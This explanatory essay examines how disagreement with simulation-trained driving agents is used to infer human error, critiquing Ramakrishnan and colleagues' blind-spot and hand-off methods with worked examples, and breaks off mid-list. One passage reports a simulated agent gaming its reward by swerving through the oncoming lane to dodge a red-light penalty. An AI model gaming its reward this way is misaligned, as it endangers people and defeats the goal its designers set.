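# Inferring human error from disagreement with agents that are optimal in simulation

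## How disagreement with a simulated agent becomes evidence of human error

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Much of the training happens in simulators, where crashes are harmless and a program can gain experience quickly. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a driving program that got 630 years' worth of driving in little more than a week. After that much practice, a program may well handle the simulated task better than a person would, which has suggested using it as a standard for judging people. If a person acts differently from the program, and the program's choice scores much better in the simulator, then the person has presumably made a mistake.

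Suppose a driver on an open road pulls over and stops. A program trained in a driving simulator would have continued at the speed limit, which earns more reward in the simulator. The disagreement looks like human error unless an ambulance is coming up behind, in which case the driver is right and the program is wrong. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives this example, imagining a simulator that covers turning and stopping but contains no emergency vehicles. Nothing in the program's training marks the situation as unusual.

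Automated cars do have trouble with emergency vehicles on real roads. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, published a call to action, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, which describes a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews, in some cases by blocking ambulances or failing to respond to flashing lights. The regulator does not trace these failures to simulators. It notes that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail, so there is little doubt that keeping out of their way is the correct choice.

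### States, actions and values

An *agent* is a program that makes decisions. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the car's position, its speed and the cars nearby. An *action* is a move available in that state, such as braking or changing lane. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, a number for how good or bad the immediate result was. The designers choose what earns a reward. Sisask and colleagues, for instance, give points for reaching a waypoint and deduct them for a collision. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and training is a search for the policy with the highest total reward. The *simulator* is whatever determines the next state and the reward during that search, such as a video-game world or a statistical model fitted to records.

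The benefits of a good action often come later, so the next reward is a poor measure of how good the action is. The usual measure is the *action value*, or Q-value, written Q(s, a). *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines it as the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

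Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three squares. An exit below the bottom square gives 1 point, a dead end above the top square gives nothing, and each step of delay multiplies a later reward by 0.9. From the middle square, moving down is worth 0.9, while moving up first and then turning round is worth about 0.73. An optimal agent moves down. If a person moves up, the middle square is an *action mismatch*, a state in which the two choose differently. The *value gap*, the value of the agent's choice minus that of the person's choice, is about 0.17. Without the discount, both moves are worth exactly 1 because both eventually reach the exit. The person who moved up then loses nothing, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of error.

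### The rule and its five assumptions

This is why the inference works with the size of the gap. In a given state, call the human's choice an error if

Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, human's action) > ε,

where both values come from the simulator and ε is a threshold for how costly a choice must be before it counts. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, state the rule in this form. A low threshold flags harmless differences of style, and a high one lets small but real mistakes through.

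The rule does not give the cause of an error. Ramakrishnan's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration*, separates errors caused by a flawed view of the world from those caused by noise or too little training. A *blind spot* is a region of states where someone makes systematic, serious errors, typically because they do not perceive or use a feature that matters. A *slip* is an error someone makes through haste, forgetting or chance, despite seeing the situation correctly. Both can produce the same gap in a single state.

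To get from a number in a simulator to a verdict on a person, one has to assume five things.

The *optimality assumption* is that the agent's policy is the best one within the simulator. If an agent has never learned to finish a tight turn and stops halfway, a person who completes the turn will disagree with it and be right. Long training does not guarantee an optimal policy. Sisask and colleagues trained two networks of different design in the same simulator with the same rewards, and on one set of test routes the first completed 56% of the distance on average and the second 84%. The test roads were new to both, which may explain some of the shortfall, but it would be rash to call either optimal without further checks.

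The *fidelity assumption* is that the available actions rank in the same order in the simulator as in the real world. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, the simulated cars took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage, until the team added a limit on friction. Compared with those cars, a person who braked before the bend would have looked timid. The surrounding traffic can also be unrealistic. Many driving agents learn by self-play, in which the other cars run the same policy, and Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that this can produce "effective but alien driving conventions incompatible with people". A human driver who departs from such a convention is adapting to the drivers who are actually there. Fitting the simulator closely to data does not help enough, because, as *Bi-Level Reinforcement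 Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) points out, tuning a simulator for accurate prediction does not take into account which aspects of the world matter for decisions. The ambulance is an *omitted feature*, something real that affects which action is best but that the simulator does not represent.

The *shared-goal assumption* is that the reward in the simulator is the goal by which the human's choice should be judged. The map that Sisask and colleagues used does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and they chose not to penalise cars for crossing either kind of line, so their agent stops at a stop sign only when other traffic is approaching. A person who stops at an empty junction is obeying the law, but under the simulator's reward they have only lost a few seconds. The agent also sometimes avoided the penalty for running a red light by swerving round the line through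 the oncoming lane. Under the same reward, a driver who waits at the light is making an error. Inferring the person's goal from behaviour alone does not solve this problem, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

The *same-follow-up assumption* is that the human has the same options, time and skill in later steps as the agent whose values are used. This assumption is needed because an action's value includes everything that happens afterwards. An agent that adjusts its steering ten times a second may do well to squeeze into a narrow gap in traffic, but a person who needs a full second to react may do better to wait, even though the simulator assigns waiting a lower value.

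The *correct-record assumption* is that the choice being judged is what the human did, or would do, in that state. If a log timestamps the driver's braking half a second late, it pairs the braking with a state in which the road was already clear. The record is more likely to be wrong when the "choice" is a prediction from a model of the person's habits.

### How large a gap is large enough

The fidelity assumption asks only for the right ranking, so a simulator may be somewhat wrong and still support the inference. How wrong it may be depends on the size of the gap. Suppose that for each action in the state, the simulated value lies within d of the real one. Then:

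- the real value of the agent's action is at least its simulated value minus d;
- the real value of the human's action is at most its simulated value plus d;
- so the real gap is at least the simulated gap minus 2d.

Only a simulated gap above 2d guarantees that the agent's action is really better than the human's. If d is 5 and the simulator values the agent's action at 80 and the human's at 72, the real values could be 75 and 77, in which case the human was right. If the simulator instead valued the human's action at 68, the gap would be 12, and the agent's action would really be better by at least 2 points. The simulated gap must be at least 2d + c to show that the human's action was worse by at least c.

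The error counts twice because the comparison involves two uncertain numbers. Proofs about whole policies contain the same step. *CyberWorld* (2026), a paper on training agents to defend computer networks, bounds the loss from trusting a simulator's best policy by adding the simulator's error about that policy to its error about the policy that is best in reality. The sum covers the worst case, where the two errors have opposite signs. If a simulator only leaves out a toll that is the same on every route, both values are wrong by the same amount and the difference between them is still correct.

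It is much harder to find d than to use it. The standard tool is the simulation lemma, which turns errors in a simulator's parts into a limit on the error in its values. In the version in *CyberWorld* the limit is

2γRe / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward in one step, e is the simulator's error about what happens next in one step, and γ is the discount (0.9 in the corridor). With R at 1, e at 1% and γ at 0.9, d comes to 1.8, while the largest possible value is 10. That is usable. For a long task one might set γ at 0.99, and then d comes to 198 when no value can exceed 100, so no gap could ever be large enough. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) replaces this with a sharper limit, one that grows less than proportionally with the error in the transitions. But a sharper formula still needs a figure for the simulator's error in the state under judgment. A figure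 measured in ordinary traffic is no use in a state with an ambulance, where the simulator is wrong about nearly everything that matters.

### Why the simulated gap tends to be too big

Gaps below 2d are generally too large more often than too small, because the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate, and a high estimate is partly a sign of upward error.

Suppose two actions are both really worth 50, and the simulator's estimate of each is independently 5 too high or 5 too low, with even odds. Each estimate is unbiased, but the higher of the two is 55 three times in four and 45 otherwise, so it averages 52.5. The gap between the two estimates is 10 half the time and zero otherwise, so it averages 5 even though the real gap is zero. With ten such actions, the highest estimate is almost always 55.

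Murphy calls this maximization bias, and statisticians call it the winner's curse. The expected maximum of noisy scores is at least as large as the maximum of their expectations. The bias persists when the winner is compared with a fixed alternative, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains for randomized experiments that compare the winning treatment with an existing one. Here, a person's choice plays much the same role as the existing treatment. For agents trained in simulators, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it simulation optimization bias. Training searches for behavior that scores well, and some behavior scores well only because the simulated physics is slightly wrong. They show that the resulting overestimate appears even when the errors in the simulator's settings are unbiased.

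The effect can be large. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied programs that assign refugees to cities to raise employment. They built an artificial data set, closely matched to the real problem, in which no policy could do better than random assignment. They then applied a published method that fits a model to the data, finds the best policy under that model and uses the same model to estimate the benefit. The method estimated gains of around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. There may still be real gains, and the method's developers have since produced estimates that do not rely on a model, but the model's own figure was not evidence for them. Bastani and colleagues also show that using an accurate model does not solve the problem. Fitting separate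 models on separate halves of the data does not solve it either, because both models can share the same systematic errors.

The 2d guarantee still holds, because it covers any pattern of errors within d. In the example with two actions, d is 5, so the spurious gap of 10 does not exceed 2d. But the common practice of choosing a threshold by intuition and treating any gap above it as the loss from the person's mistake is less reliable.

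### The ambulance in numbers

Noise of this kind spreads errors over all states, while an omitted feature concentrates them in some. A small calculation with invented figures illustrates how strongly.

Suppose 10,000 states look alike to the agent, with an open road and a large vehicle behind, and it drives on in all of them. In 2% of these states the vehicle is an ambulance, and the right action is to pull over. The human driver notices most ambulances and pulls over in 95% of those states. When the vehicle is not an ambulance, the driver pulls over needlessly 1% of the time.

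| | Ambulance | No ambulance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pulls over | 190 | 98 | 288 |
| Human drives on | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Although the agent is right in 98% of the states, counting every disagreement with it as a human error would be wrong about 66% of the time. The agent and the human disagree in only 288 states, and the human is right in 190 of them.

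Raising the threshold does not help. The 288 states look identical in the simulator, so they all have the same value gap, and any threshold flags either all of them or none. More training in the simulator does not help either. Ramakrishnan and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an agent cannot learn there to treat real states differently when they collapse into one simulated state. The rule also misses the 10 ambulances that the driver failed to notice, because the driver and the agent agree in those cases and are both wrong.

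The agent's high overall score is misleading because it comes mostly from states in which a competent driver does the same thing, and looking only at disagreements excludes those states. Ambulances are present in 2% of all states but in 66% of the disputed ones. Disagreements are concentrated where the simulator is incomplete, because a person who sees more has a reason to act differently there. *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, MIT CSAIL's account of the 2018 and 2019 work, describes a related problem. If a system acts correctly nine times in ten in situations it cannot tell apart, a majority vote labels the situation safe, even though the system acts wrongly when an ambulance is present.

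The 66% depends on the figures chosen. If the driver pulled over needlessly 5% of the time instead of 1%, the human would be right in only 28% of the disagreements. If that rate stayed at 1% but ambulances turned up in one state in a thousand, the share would fall to about 9%. In both cases, most disagreements would be human errors. What a disagreement shows therefore depends on how often the omitted feature occurs and how often the person errs without it. The first figure has to come from outside the simulator, and the second is what the comparison was supposed to measure.

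## A driving agent and a human partner who both have blind spots

A 2019 method by Ramakrishnan and colleagues decides whether a driving agent or its human partner should have control in each state. It does this before the agent drives on a real road, by estimating how often each is likely to be wrong. Neither can be trusted to judge the other, because both have blind spots. In the paper's running example, the agent has never encountered an ambulance, and the human is uncomfortable driving among large trucks. Unlike the group's 2018 study, which treated the human's choices as correct, this method allows for human error.

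Because the method uses no rewards from the real world and no record of how the human's decisions turned out, it can infer human error only by comparing the human's choices with the agent's. It uses the agent's policy and value estimates from the simulator, a limited set of human demonstrations, and the sensor readings for each state.

### Three worlds

The agent trains in a simulator with cars and trucks but no ambulances. The human drives in a "demo world", a restricted version of the real world where the human is at ease. It has ambulances but no trucks. The real world has both trucks and ambulances. Actions, rewards and the rules for what happens next are the same in all three worlds, so they differ only in which states occur.

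The agent receives each state as a list of features, such as its lane, the distance to the nearest car, or whether an ambulance is close behind. Its sensors can supply all of these, but it has learned to use only the ones that affected its reward in training. The readings that would reveal an ambulance never affected its reward in the simulator, so the agent ignores them. Ramakrishnan's thesis describes this as selective attention, in which the agent and human both have rich perception but each focuses on a subset of the features. If the human's driving can show that an ignored reading matters, the agent can use it without new sensors.

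### The premise and the value gap

The authors define a human blind spot by real-world values. A state s belongs to one if

Q\*(s, best action) − Q\*(s, human's action) > ε,

where Q\* is the action value in the real world under the best possible policy. Nobody has Q\*, so in simulated states the method falls back on the simulated value gap, with a predicted action in place of the human's own:

ΔQ(s) = Qᵃ(s, agent's action) − Qᵃ(s, predicted human action).

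Qᵃ is the action value under the agent's own policy, as learned in the simulator. If ΔQ(s) exceeds ε, the state counts as a human blind spot.

This substitution needs a strong premise, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues state: "the agent policy is optimal for any state in simulation". Any large departure from that policy by the human must then be the human's mistake. They base the premise on the agent's extensive training and on some of its sensors being more accurate than human perception. They also assume that all of the agent's errors in the real world come from missing features, and none from unrealistic physics, a badly chosen reward or too little training. But the simulated states include every state the agent visited while learning. An agent that is excellent on average can still have poor value estimates for states it visited only a few times, and the labels don't distinguish these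 states from others the agent visited.

The formula also calculates the value of the human's action as if the agent took over at the next step. This assumption is more realistic for a team that can swap control than for a person driving alone, but it still fails whenever the human keeps driving.

### Recovering what the agent ignored

No human drives in the simulator, so the authors supply the human's side of the comparison with behaviour cloning, which fits a model to a person's recorded choices to predict what that person would do in a given state. Their clone is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the totals into a probability for each action. They treat every feature with a non-zero weight as one the human uses.

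Some of these features only repeat what the agent already knows. If the agent measures the distance to the car ahead with a proximity sensor, a car detector in the camera image may predict the human's choices without adding anything new. A greedy elimination removes such duplicates:

1. Start with the agent's features plus all the features the human appears to use, and measure how accurately a model predicts the demonstrated actions from them.
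2. Leave out each of the human's extra features in turn and retrain the model without it.
3. If the best of these smaller models is no less accurate than the original, discard the feature it lacks, choosing at random among ties.
4. Repeat until every further removal lowers the accuracy.

The remaining features are the missing features, which help explain the human's choices but are not covered by the agent's own features. The procedure is also meant to drop distractors. If trees are green in the simulator and red everywhere else, an alarm for unfamiliar states would go off constantly, but this procedure should drop tree colour because it does not help predict anyone's steering.

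Selecting features by accuracy can discard ones that matter for rare events, though. Suppose an ambulance detector goes off in 90 demonstrated states, 30 with a real ambulance and 60 with a white van, and the human pulls over only for the ambulances. The most common action when the detector goes off is still to drive on, so a model that predicts the most common action is equally accurate with or without the detector. The procedure therefore discards the detector, even though an alarm means a one-in-three chance of an ambulance. Removing features one at a time can also lose features that matter only as a group, a related weakness that the paper mentions, but enough features survived in its experiments for good performance.

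### How the labels divide the blame

The method next gives each state one label for the agent and one for the human.

| World | Comparison | Agent's label | Human's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Value gap of ε or less | Safe | Safe |
| Simulator | Value gap above ε | Safe | Blind spot |
| Demonstrations | Same action | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstrations | Different actions, a missing feature is active | Blind spot | Safe |
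| Demonstrations | Different actions, no missing feature is active | Safe | Blind spot |

A feature is active when it has the value 1, as when the detector for an ambulance close behind is on.

The agent always acts optimally in the simulator. In the demonstrations, it can be wrong only when a missing feature is active, so any other mismatch is treated as a human error. The paper's argument is that without such a feature there is no reason to think the agent's action is suboptimal, so the human has probably made a random error. The data should include these errors because they affect how control should be shared. If the human errs in 20% of ordinary states and the agent does not, a system that doesn't account for the errors would give the two equal shares of control in ordinary states, and the driving would get worse.

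The demonstration rules don't use the value gap, because the agent has no trustworthy values for states with ambulances. Any difference in action counts as a disagreement, including a harmless preference for the left lane. The active feature need not have caused the disagreement. If the human changes lane for no reason while an ambulance passes at a safe distance, the rules attribute the blind spot to the agent. The labels can therefore be unfair to both the agent and the human, but they are unfair to the human in exactly the states where the agent's sensors are least informative.

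### A cue that no sensor carries

If the human pulls over on hearing a siren, but the car has no microphone and no other feature indicates the ambulance, then no missing feature can be active and the human's correct response looks like an error. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not claim to cover this case. They assume that the sensors carry something that correlates with each blind spot, and they note that a detector picking up 30% of ambulances would let the method hand control to the human in those states.

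For example, 1,000 demonstrated states might look alike apart from the detector, with an ambulance in 100 of them. The human pulls over for every ambulance and otherwise drives on. The detector goes off for 30 of the ambulances, misses the other 70, and never gives a false alarm. The 30 detected cases count as agent blind spots. If the labels use what the human actually did, the 70 missed cases count as human errors, even though the human was right to pull over.

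The published equation, however, compares the agent's action with the clone's prediction, even in demonstrated states where the human's actual action was recorded. The clone has no access to the siren either. In the 970 states where the detector is silent, the human drove on 900 times and pulled over 70 times, so a clone that outputs the most likely action predicts driving on. This matches the agent's action, so the 70 states with ambulances are labeled safe for both the agent and the human.

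Suppose instead that the demonstrations contain 100 ambulance states and 50 ordinary ones. The detector now doesn't go off in 120 states, and the human pulled over in 70 of them, so the clone predicts pulling over in all 120. The human gets 120 blind-spot labels, including 50 for states in which the human drove on, as the agent would have. In all of these versions, the agent gets no blind-spot label for the ambulances its detector missed.

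The clone can hide slips in the same way. A person who deviates at random in 20% of states acts as usual in the rest, so a clone that outputs the most likely action leaves the deviations out. Mismatches meant to reveal random human errors may then mostly reflect errors in the clone.

A record of outcomes makes it possible to detect that a person is using a cue from outside the features. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this. The test pairs cases with nearly identical features, swaps the expert's two decisions within each pair with probability one half, and checks whether the swapped decisions fit the outcomes as well as the originals did. If the expert's departures were only noise, the swaps would make no difference on average. Suppose that in each of ten pairs of look-alike road states, one state contains an ambulance, and the driver pulled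 over only in that state. Every swap then makes the decisions worse, so a round of random swaps fits the outcomes as well as the original decisions only if it swaps no pair, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Such a result would be strong evidence that the driver had noticed something real, even if nobody could tell what it was.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency-room decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the physicians, yet the physicians' decisions contained information about the outcomes that was missing from the score's inputs. An expert can therefore be less accurate than an algorithm overall and still have information that the algorithm lacks. The 2019 labels don't include outcomes, so they can't be used to distinguish an informed departure from a careless one.

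### Choices that the human never made

The correct-record assumption is less likely to hold in the simulated states, where the human's action is always a prediction. The demonstrations contain no trucks, so every truck feature is zero throughout and the data give the regression no basis for weighting it. The clone drives near a truck as if it were not there. The simulator assigns such driving a low value, the gap exceeds ε, and the state is labelled a human blind spot. A professional with twenty years' experience of driving among trucks would get the same label as a novice if both gave their demonstrations on a truck-free road.

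Ramakrishnan and colleagues justify this by assuming that people demonstrate where they are well trained and avoid what they find difficult. That is a reasonable guess for trucks, but a person may have chosen a road without trucks because it was the nearest one, and we can't tell from the demonstrations which explanation is right.

This limitation applies to behaviour cloning in general. A survey of robot learning, *Physical AI* (2026), notes that all variants of behaviour cloning train only on demonstrated states. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) counts covariate shift, a difference between the states a model learned from and those it meets in use, among the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies. The usual worry is that a robot running the clone will drift into unfamiliar states and fail there. The 2019 method never runs the clone, but it attributes the clone's failures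 in unfamiliar states to the person.

A clone of this kind also treats a person's choice as depending only on the present state. *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of how agents can learn from human interventions, found otherwise in data from real people. The estimated value of the agent's action, relative to the best action, was about the same in states where people intervened as in states where they did not. People intervened after progress had stalled or reversed. If drivers behave similarly, a model that uses only the current state will mispredict them however many demonstrations it has, and a gap calculated from its prediction will also be wrong.

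### From labels to a hand-off

Simulated states are cheap and demonstrations are scarce, so a model trained on all the labels together would see far too many human blind spots. The authors correct for this by estimating how common each kind of state is in the real world. Let h be the share of real states that are human blind spots, a the share that are agent blind spots, and n the share where either could safely act. They assume that the simulator contains only the human's blind spots and states safe for both, that the demo world contains only the agent's blind spots and states safe for both, and that the proportions within each world are realistic. Then:

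- h / (h + n) is the share of simulated states with a human blind-spot label;
- a / (a + n) is the share of demonstrated states with an agent blind-spot label;
- h + a + n = 1.

Suppose the two shares are 30% and 20%. The first equation gives h = (0.3 / 0.7)n, or about 0.429n, and the second gives a = (0.2 / 0.8)n, or 0.25n. The sum of n, h and a is then about 1.679n, which must equal 1, so n is about 0.60, h about 0.26 and a about 0.15.

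Because the shares must add up to 1, a mistake about the human changes the estimate for the agent. If a poor clone raised the human's share of blind spots in the simulator from 30% to 50%, h would rise to 0.44 and a would fall from 0.15 to 0.11, even though the evidence about the agent had not changed.

The equations have no term for states in which both parties are wrong, and the authors say that the method does not handle joint blind spots. If trucks are nearby in 30% of real states and ambulances, independently, in 20%, then 24% of states have only a truck, 14% only an ambulance, 56% neither and 6% both. Leaving out the last group and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 gives the method's figures of 0.26, 0.15 and 0.60, after rounding. Those figures therefore cover only the real states in which at most one driver fails.

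*Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023) describes a manager program trained to choose between a simulated human driver and an automated one in conditions such as fog, which can impair either or both. The manager learns from collisions, so it does not need to infer errors from disagreement. It avoided collisions whenever one of the drivers was able to. When neither driver can see the danger, choosing between them does not help, and a safe system would need another option, such as slowing down.

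Ramakrishnan and colleagues complete the 2019 method by resampling the labelled states to match the estimated proportions and training two random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees. One forest uses a state's features to estimate pₐ, the probability that the state is a blind spot for the agent, and the other uses them to estimate pₕ, the probability that it is a blind spot for the human. The agent acts if pₐ ≤ pₕ, and otherwise the human acts.

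The rule gives control to whichever party has the lower risk, however high both risks are. With pₐ at 0.40 and pₕ at 0.45, the agent keeps control despite a 40% chance that it is in a blind spot. The agent also keeps control in a tie, so it would probably drive past most of the 70 undetected ambulances that were labeled safe for both parties. The rule also doesn't account for how much harm each party's mistake would do.

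The estimate pₕ is also the same for a fresh driver and an exhausted one if the road looks the same. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most research on handing decisions to experts assumes that an expert's reliability is fixed. Their system uses the expert's recent outcomes to anticipate changes in reliability from causes such as fatigue, and it made better hand-off decisions than earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. A driving version would again need data on which of the driver's recent choices had been right.

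### The Catcher and highway experiments

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two small games. The "real world" in each was another program, so they could measure the reward that the method never uses.

In Catcher, the player moves left, moves right or stays put to catch falling fruit. Each attribute of a fruit, such as red or large, has 19 features, one for each position relative to the player from −9 to +9. Another 20 features describe textures that differ between the simulator and the real world but do not affect play. The agent trained on red and blue fruit of a single size, so it learned to ignore size. The human trained only on blue fruit, both large and small. Large blue fruit were the agent's blind spots, and small red fruit were the human's.

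The highway game has three lanes, and the driver can move left, move right or stay in lane. Five features give the driver's lane, and 20 describe trees. Each vehicle type (car, ambulance and truck) has 27 features, nine per lane, describing the nearest vehicles. The agent's blind spots were states with ambulances nearby, and the human's were states with trucks nearby.

The study compared its hand-off with the agent alone, the human alone and an "optimal" hand-off. The "optimal" hand-off used another Q-learning program, trained in the real-world version of the game, which learned from rewards whether to pick the agent's action or the human's.

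In both games, the learned hand-off came close to the optimal one and earned more reward than either party alone, even as the proportion of agent blind spots varied. It gave the agent more of the control. On the highway, the best achievable reward fell as ambulances became more common, because some states contained so many that neither driver had a safe move.

The distractor test shows that the results depend heavily on the list of missing features. With enough demonstrations, the full method learned to ignore textures and trees and matched the optimal hand-off. A version without feature selection associated red trees with agent blind spots, because trees were green in the highway simulator and red everywhere else. Since every real state had red trees, this version always gave the human control. Omitting a relevant cue from the list makes the method treat correct human choices as errors,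 and including a spurious one makes it treat human errors as correct.

The last experiment added random errors to the human's driving on the highway. Rewards fell, but the learned hand-off held up better than the alternatives because it chose the agent wherever both seemed able to act. It even beat the "optimal" hand-off, which had learned with a human who made no random errors.

The "human" in all these tests was a Q-learning program trained in the demo world. Its training included no trucks or red fruit, so a clone that ignored them was well placed to predict its actions. It chose those actions from features that the agent's sensors supplied, including a complete set of ambulance features, and could not have responded to a siren. It also had the same reward as the agent. The experiments are good evidence that the method can combine two programs with complementary gaps in their training,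 but this simulated human satisfied by design the assumptions that are most doubtful for a real person.

### Whether over-flagging is cautious

The authors defend using disagreement on the grounds that it is cautious. They argue that mismatches can indicate suboptimal behaviour, and that unsafe states are generally a subset of suboptimal ones. A system that predicts mismatches well is therefore likely to flag too many states as blind spots, which would make the hand-off conservative.

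Flagging the human too often would be harmless if a flag led to something safe, such as slowing down, but in this system a flag against one driver shifts control towards the other. Suppose that in some state the agent would err 30% of the time and the human 10%. With accurate estimates, the human drives. If over-flagging raises the estimate of the human's error probability, pₕ, to 0.35, the agent drives instead and errors become three times as frequent. Over-flagging the human is therefore harmless only in states where the agent errs no more often than the human.

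In ordinary traffic that resembles the simulator, the agent is probably at least as good as the human, so the defence works there. But when the sensors miss an ambulance, the agent's input looks just like ordinary traffic, so the estimates are the same. The extra caution about the human then puts the agent in charge of the situation it handles worst.

The defence also works only if every unsafe state is a mismatch, which is a stronger claim than that every unsafe state is suboptimal. If both drivers miss an ambulance, there is no mismatch, so the labelling rule flags neither. When there is a mismatch, it flags only one driver. A cautious rule would flag both until there was evidence about which was right.

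### Other standards for judging the driver

Some newer systems judge the driver without using a simulated value gap. *Diffusion-SAFE* (Fan and Kennedy, 2025) still predicts what the human will do, but only for the next few moments of a drive in progress. It uses the driver's recent actions and the view of the track to generate a range of plans the driver may be about to carry out. A plan is unsafe if it would take the car off the drivable surface or into a mapped obstacle. When the share of unsafe plans passes a threshold, an automated copilot gradually takes over. The handover succeeded in 93% of trials in simulation and 87% with a real robotic race car.

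A short prediction based on what the driver has just done is much safer than a guess about roads the driver has never demonstrated on. Leaving the track is also an error under almost any goal, which makes the shared-goal assumption easier to accept. But the map can still omit something relevant. A driver who swerves off the mapped surface to avoid a dog would trigger the copilot, because its safety check doesn't account for the dog.

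*SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) uses the driver's action as a clue to what the automated system may have missed. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, receives three camera frames, the automated system's plan and a description of what the driver is doing. It infers the driver's intention, then selects the driver's plan, the automated plan or a mixture. In one scenario, the driver brakes hard and glances left as a fire engine approaches, and the model infers that the driver is probably giving way and that continuing could be dangerous. In another, sun glare washes out the camera image and the model defers to the driver. Under the 2019 labels, by contrast, a disagreement with no recognised cause is treated as evidence of human error.

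The researchers tested the system in a driving simulator with a mock human whose plans were correct 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The system accepted every correct human plan at all three levels. With the least reliable human, 90% of its decisions were right, and one in five of the human plans it accepted was wrong. The researchers also surveyed 38 people about 40 scenarios and report 92% agreement with the system's choices. That figure includes the 6.6% of answers in which respondents found the choice acceptable but had a better plan. The respondents saw the same frames and descriptions as the model, so they could not have noticed a cue missing from both. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet run more extensive live experiments with people.

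Scripted partners remain common in this research. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must learn when to give up control to an expert they never meet during training, and its benchmark also uses simulated experts. *BATON* (2026) records real drivers switching driving assistance on and later taking back control. In its hardest takeover task, the data end at least a second before the driver touches the controls, so a model has to predict the takeover from the road, the driver and the car's motion. Records like these could replace some of the clone's predictions with drivers' actual choices, though they don't show whether a driver was right to take over.

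Even if the clone were replaced, the agent would still be the standard for judging human error, and a good partner may be a poor standard. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, analyse teams in which the human and the machine see different features, so each can distinguish states that look identical to the other. The human hands over a decision whenever the machine does better on average across the states the human cannot tell apart. Designers should therefore optimise the machine for the states in which it will have control, even if it does worse in the others. The paper proves that such a machine can be an arbitrarily better teammate than the best standalone one, although finding it is computationally hard in general. For instance, if a human always takes over near ambulances, the car wastes time by slowing down for every large vehicle in case it is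 an ambulance. A car designed for that partnership would be deliberately unprepared for ambulances, so a driver's disagreement with it near one would not be a sign of driver error.

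## The same disagreement read as the agent's error

The 2019 method grew out of a 2018 study in which Ramakrishnan and colleagues trusted the human completely and treated every disagreement as the agent's error. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) extended that study and tested what happens when neither side is optimal. Both papers give the agent an "oracle", a helper who sees the true state of the world and gives correct feedback.

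The test for an error is still a value gap, but with the roles reversed and the values taken from the real world. The agent's action is acceptable in state s if

Q_real(s, best action) − Q_real(s, agent's action) < δ,

where δ sets how lenient the helper is. A person would simply judge whether the action was all right. The experiments used a program in the helper's place, trained on the version of the game that stood for reality, so Q_real was known.

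### Many real states behind one observation

In the driving example, the agent receives the same *observation* (list of feature values) for an ambulance as for a big white car. A policy assigns one action to each observation, so the agent has to treat the two vehicles alike, however long it trains in the simulator.

Training on real roads would not solve the problem either. Suppose 2% of these vehicles are ambulances, and the agent loses 1 point for a needless stop and 20 for blocking an ambulance. It then loses an average of 0.4 points by driving on and 0.98 by pulling over, so it learns to block ambulances. If the penalty for blocking one is 100 points, it loses an average of 2 points by driving on, so it learns to pull over for every big white car.

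So Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave the agent's policy unchanged and train a second model to predict where it will fail. They call an observation a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that produce that observation. Under this definition, one report of an unacceptable action is enough to identify a blind spot, but no number of acceptable reports can completely rule one out. If ambulances make up 2% of encounters, there is a 36% chance that 50 encounters include none, and about a 5% chance that 150 include none.

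The model must also make predictions for observations nobody has labelled. As in the 2019 method, this works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour. The agent cannot tell the ambulance from the white car, but it can learn to ask for help near large white vehicles.

### Corrections and demonstrations

The helper can give feedback by letting the agent drive and correcting it when it is about to do something unacceptable. Each label then concerns the agent's own action, but the helper has to watch the whole time. Real people also react late, as the 2020 paper acknowledges, and a late correction can assign the error to the wrong state.

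Demonstrations are easier to collect. The helper drives while the agent compares each of the helper's actions with its own choice and records every mismatch as "unacceptable". Some of these labels are wrong because a state can have two acceptable actions, such as passing a slow car on the left or on the right.

The helper could review the mismatches and say which ones mattered, but this may be hard for a person. *Physical AI* notes that human operators struggle to say what a robot should have done in a state they are not controlling.

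### Combining contradictory labels

After a while the agent has a pile of labels for each observation, and many of them conflict. The papers combine them with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a method from 1979 for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It is a form of expectation maximisation, which alternates between guessing the answers and estimating how noisy the labels are:

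1. Start with the share of unacceptable labels for each observation as a first guess at the probability that it is a blind spot.
2. From these guesses, estimate how common blind spots are and how often blind spots and safe observations each produce an unacceptable label.
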